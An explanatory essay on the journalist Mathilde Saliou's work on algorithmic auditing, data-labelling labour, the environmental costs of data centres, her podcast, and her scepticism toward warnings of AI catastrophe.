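Reporters usually face the same obstacle as these complainants, because the code is secret. Saliou's Dataharvest session in June 2024 was about this problem, and the "tapping" in its title describes the general approach well. A reporter who can't open the system can still study what goes into it, what comes out and what happens to people afterwards.

Saliou's articles mostly start with the people harmed. One well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure can happen, and Eliott's sequence of letters and waiting times also gives a good idea of how, but one case can't show how often it happens. The article's two main cases are also connected, because Violet had asked Eliott for help with her own records. People whose records changed without trouble had little reason to talk to a reporter, and those who gave up trying to change theirs are hard to find.

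Pénicaud's requests for documents let analysts calculate whether welfare checks were discriminatory, which had been only a suspicion. Her colleague Valérie Pras said she explains an algorithm by breaking it into small parts to show where the computer intervenes. This also makes it easier to see which decisions officials make.

Freedom of information laws mostly cover public bodies, so reporters investigating companies often have to test the product from outside, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with facial analysis. This depends partly on whether the company tolerates it. AlgorithmWatch reports that X blocked its research into sexualised AI images. Navigation apps are easier to test because anyone can ask them for a route. AlgorithmWatch's *In Berlin, Google Maps and TomTom encourage car drivers to disregard the law* reported that both services were directing drivers through streets reserved for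 bicycles. Google corrected its directions for the streets named in the article but kept sending drivers down other cycle streets in Germany.

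## The hidden costs of AI: reporting at Next and L'Envers de la tech

Saliou's second book, *L'Envers de la tech*, is about costs of digital technology that its users do not see. Les Pérégrines published it with the subtitle *ce que le numérique fait au monde* ("what digital technology does to the world"). The publication date is unknown, but Saliou was due to sign copies at the Fête de l'Humanité in September 2026. *Journalisme, mission impossible ?* (Bremme, 2026), an issue of the trends magazine of the public broadcaster France Télévisions, gives the book four pages under a headline about the "invisible cost" of digital technology.

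Saliou's interviews and podcast episodes cover two kinds of "invisible" cost. Some costs are included in the price but not itemised, such as the wages of people who label data or a data centre's electricity bill. Customers already pay these, so the complaint has to be that the wages are too low or that customers would object if they knew. Other costs, such as the strain on a local power grid, are not in the price, and somebody else pays them.

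### The people who prepare the data

Data work is the human labour of collecting, labelling and checking the data developers use to train and test AI systems. Saliou's interview with Clément Le Ludec about data work appeared in October 2026, on the day his book *Les damnés de la donnée* came out. The title echoes *Les damnés de la terre*, Frantz Fanon's book on colonialism. Le Ludec's 190-page essay is about people who label data for the French market. He studied annotators in Madagascar and also spoke to the founders of French technology start-ups.

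Le Ludec told Saliou that he started in 2018 with the sociologists Paola Tubaro and Antonio Casilli on the DiPLab research project. For a year and a half they studied people in France who did small paid tasks online, to find out whether the money was a supplement or essential income. Many people in the sample lived on the RSA, the French minimum income benefit. For them, he said, €50 a month from click work was more than a supplement. That was about 9% of the roughly €550 a month that a single person on the RSA received in 2018. Most micro-workers probably depended on the money less, since DiPLab estimated in 2019 that around 15,000 people in France did such tasks every week, while more than 260,000 did them occasionally.

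The work includes more than labelling. In 2020, Tubaro, Casilli and their colleague Marion Coville divided it into three roles. A trainer prepares examples before the software exists, for instance by drawing boxes around the pedestrians in thousands of street photographs. A verifier checks and corrects the software's output, such as the transcript of a voice command. An imitator does the task while the customer believes software is doing it. Better software might eventually reduce the need for imitators, but developers still need trainers and verifiers whenever they want it to do something new.

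Language helps explain why French companies send this work to Madagascar. Earlier research had shown that Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, led to heavy outsourcing of English-language annotation to India. Le Ludec said that far less was known about the French equivalent, so when he got funding for a doctorate he looked at French-speaking Africa. Most French click work goes to Madagascar, according to the headline of an earlier Next brief that Saliou links to, but this is hard to verify because companies rarely publish who labels their data.

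In 2023, Le Ludec, Casilli, Tubaro and Maxime Cornet reported that annotators in Madagascar earned between €96 and €126 a month. These wages were low by French standards but well above the Malagasy minimum. People who defend such jobs usually argue that they pay better than the local alternatives. That is a good reason to want the jobs to continue, but a weaker one for leaving pay unchanged, since a French start-up could raise it considerably and still spend much less than it would on staff in Paris.

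Le Ludec says people overlook the work because not seeing it "suits us", a phrase used in the interview's headline. In her introduction, Saliou summarises his argument that stories about automation leave out the preparation of data, and that companies should properly value annotators' expertise. The line under the headline imitates a salesman: "Buy my automatic machine! It is beautiful, it is magical!" The joke suggests a plausible motive, since investors generally pay more for a software company, which can serve new customers at little extra cost, than for one that has to hire people as it grows. But a start-up may also leave its annotators unmentioned without deceiving anyone, because customers never ask.

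European law does little for these workers. The EU's directive on platform work makes it easier for people who work through an app or website to claim employee rights, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers work done in the EU, so it could help a micro-worker in Lille but not an annotator in Antananarivo. A 2017 French law requires companies to monitor their foreign suppliers for abuses, but only if they have at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, which excludes start-ups.

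The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, requires developers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to manage annotation and labelling properly so that their data is fit for its purpose. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. They cover the quality of the data but not annotators' pay. Still, having to document how data was labelled will make it harder for companies to deny that people did the work.

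### What a data centre costs, and whom

Saliou covered the physical side of digital technology in *Entre la chaise et le clavier*, her podcast for Next. In the fifth episode, according to the podcast directory Rephonic, members of the Marseille collective Le Nuage était sous nos pieds ("the cloud was under our feet") explained how they make the effects of digital infrastructure on their region visible. Submarine cables from Africa, the Middle East and Asia come ashore in Marseille, and data centres have clustered around them.

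The best argument against worrying about AI's environmental impact is that the impact per request is small. Some of the best figures come from the Paris company Mistral, which worked with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environment agency ADEME on an analysis of its Large 2 model, published in July 2025. Training the model and running it for 18 months had emitted 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and used 281,000 cubic metres of water. An answer about a page long accounted for 1.14 grams of emissions and 45 millilitres of water. Someone who asked for twenty such answers every day would emit about 8 kilograms a year, roughly a thousandth of an average French person's carbon footprint.

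Google's figures, from August 2025, are lower still, at 0.03 grams and 0.26 millilitres for a typical text request to its Gemini assistant. Part of the difference arises because Google subtracts the clean electricity it buys and counts only the water that cools its own data centres, whereas Mistral's analysis includes water used elsewhere in the supply chain. Users comparing the two companies therefore can't conclude from these figures that Gemini is nearly forty times cleaner.

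These averages do not address the concerns of people in Marseille, because an impact that is trivial when spread over hundreds of millions of users may be large for the few districts that host the data centres. Greater efficiency also does not guarantee lower total energy use. Google reported that the energy used by a typical Gemini request had fallen 33-fold in a year, yet its data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023. The impact per answer is the right figure for an individual deciding whether to use a chatbot, but a town deciding whether to accept a data centre needs to know the load on its own grid and water supply.

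The AI Act makes some of this information available to regulators, but not to the town. Since August 2025, developers releasing a new general-purpose model, the kind used in chatbots, have had to document its known or estimated energy consumption. They must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, but don't have to publish it. Some models released under open licences are exempt.

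Opposition to data centres was spreading by the time Saliou left Next. In her November newsletter, she mentioned demonstrations against them across Europe. She also announced that she would join a round table at a Paris library on 26 November on whether responsible digital technology is possible. The other speakers were the journalist Christelle Gilabert and Thomas Planques, founder of the association Game Impact.

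### *Entre la chaise et le clavier*

The podcast takes its name from an old joke among computer technicians that the fault lies "between the chair and the keyboard", meaning with the user. Saliou launched it for Next, released episodes about once a month, and had reached episode 14 when she left. Most of the episodes listed in spring 2026 were interviews about how a technology affects a particular group of people, though one was about a biologist who uses digital tools to popularise science.

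Next seems to have had an earlier podcast series called *Algorithmique*. The web addresses for *Entre la chaise et le clavier* on Apple and other services still contain "next-algorithmique". Rephonic counted 23 episodes in the spring of 2026, when the newest was number eight, so about fifteen must belong to something else. Saliou probably presented the earlier series too, because a listener thanked "Mathilde" in a review at least a year old, and at one episode a month the current podcast could hardly have started before the autumn of 2025. The titles and exact dates of the earlier episodes are unknown.

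In the sixth episode of the newer series, the translator Margot Nguyen Béraud described how the spread of AI is affecting translators' work. She belongs to En chair et en os ("in flesh and blood"), a collective that defends human translation. AI can partly replace translators' work, whereas Le Ludec's annotators have jobs because of it.

Some workers gain from the same technology. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. The agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced improved most. Any account of AI's harms should weigh them against this benefit. But the finding would not reassure a translator, because the study did not measure whether clients order more work or hire fewer people when each worker can do more.

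People who share much of Saliou's outlook also object that criticism of technology can become one-sided. One of them is Irénée Régnauld, her podcast guest in September 2026 and a cofounder of Le Mouton numérique, an association critical of technology. In *Dépasser les binarismes de la tech*, a review published that month, Guillaud (2026) writes that Régnauld's new essay, *La sommation technologique*, rejects the simplifications of both technology's champions and its opponents, and describes the anti-technology position as a drift into moralism. Régnauld wants criticism that is democratic and tied to particular situations. By that standard, it is a poor argument to say that AI uses too much water, but a good one to say that a particular data centre would take water a town needs in August, provided it's true.

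Saliou's last episode, on the town of Échirolles and its move to free software, passes that test better than a general attack on American platforms would. Her guest, Nicolas Vivant, discussed the town's independence and how far free software helps to control costs at a time of austerity. He also described how the move had changed some residents' habits. The risk at issue is dependence, which users notice mainly when a service fails. Saliou cites an estimate that Microsoft's outage in November 2026 cost the companies affected up to $500 million. That figure illustrates the risk but does not settle whether a town should switch, because a town that runs its own systems can have outages too, and has fewer engineers to repair them.

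### AI catastrophe and state repression

In September 2026, an engineer who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned with a warning about where AI was going, and the French press covered it widely. Saliou responded on LinkedIn, then in her newsletter, under a heading that means "It is not an AI-pocalypse we should worry about". She wrote that she would be concerned if this were not the "hundred and fiftieth time" such a story had made the news, each time prompted by people from the industry that builds the technology.

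Neither reason is strong. People who expect a disaster will keep warning of it until it happens or somebody prevents it, so repetition is no evidence either way. The industry's interest in making its products sound powerful justifies some suspicion, but an engineer who resigns usually gives up money. Nor do the warnings always start with the industry. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit led by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, organised the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Saliou does not claim that a catastrophe is impossible, and she offers no argument about what advanced AI could or could not do.

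She is more worried by *Automation and Repression*, a working paper by the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu and his fellow economists A. Arda Gitmez and Mehdi Shadmehr. Their mathematical model has two groups, capitalists and workers who live on their wages. Each capitalist chooses how much to automate, and automating more brings more profit. The workers can coordinate and revolt, and they become more likely to do so as inequality grows. But one company's automation adds very little to the danger of revolt, so its owner ignores that effect. Since every owner does the same, they automate more than they would want to as a group. The state then has to deal with the unrest. In Saliou's summary, every version of the model ends in repression at some point, even when the state starts out democratic.

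She connects this with the concentration of wealth, citing an Oxfam calculation that twelve people, nine of them Americans from the technology industry, own more than the poorest 4.1 billion. The connection is reasonable, but the model can't show how likely repression is in France or anywhere else. Saliou calls the economists' cases "experiments", which could mislead readers because they are calculations from assumptions. Showing that real governments behave this way would take evidence of what governments did in places where automation spread quickly.

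The two dangers also have more in common than she suggests in her heading. Many people who warn of an AI catastrophe argue that each laboratory gains by moving faster and bears only a small part of the risk it creates, so they all go faster than any of them would choose. The reasoning is the same in the model she recommends, with factory owners in place of laboratories and a revolt in place of a loss of control over AI.
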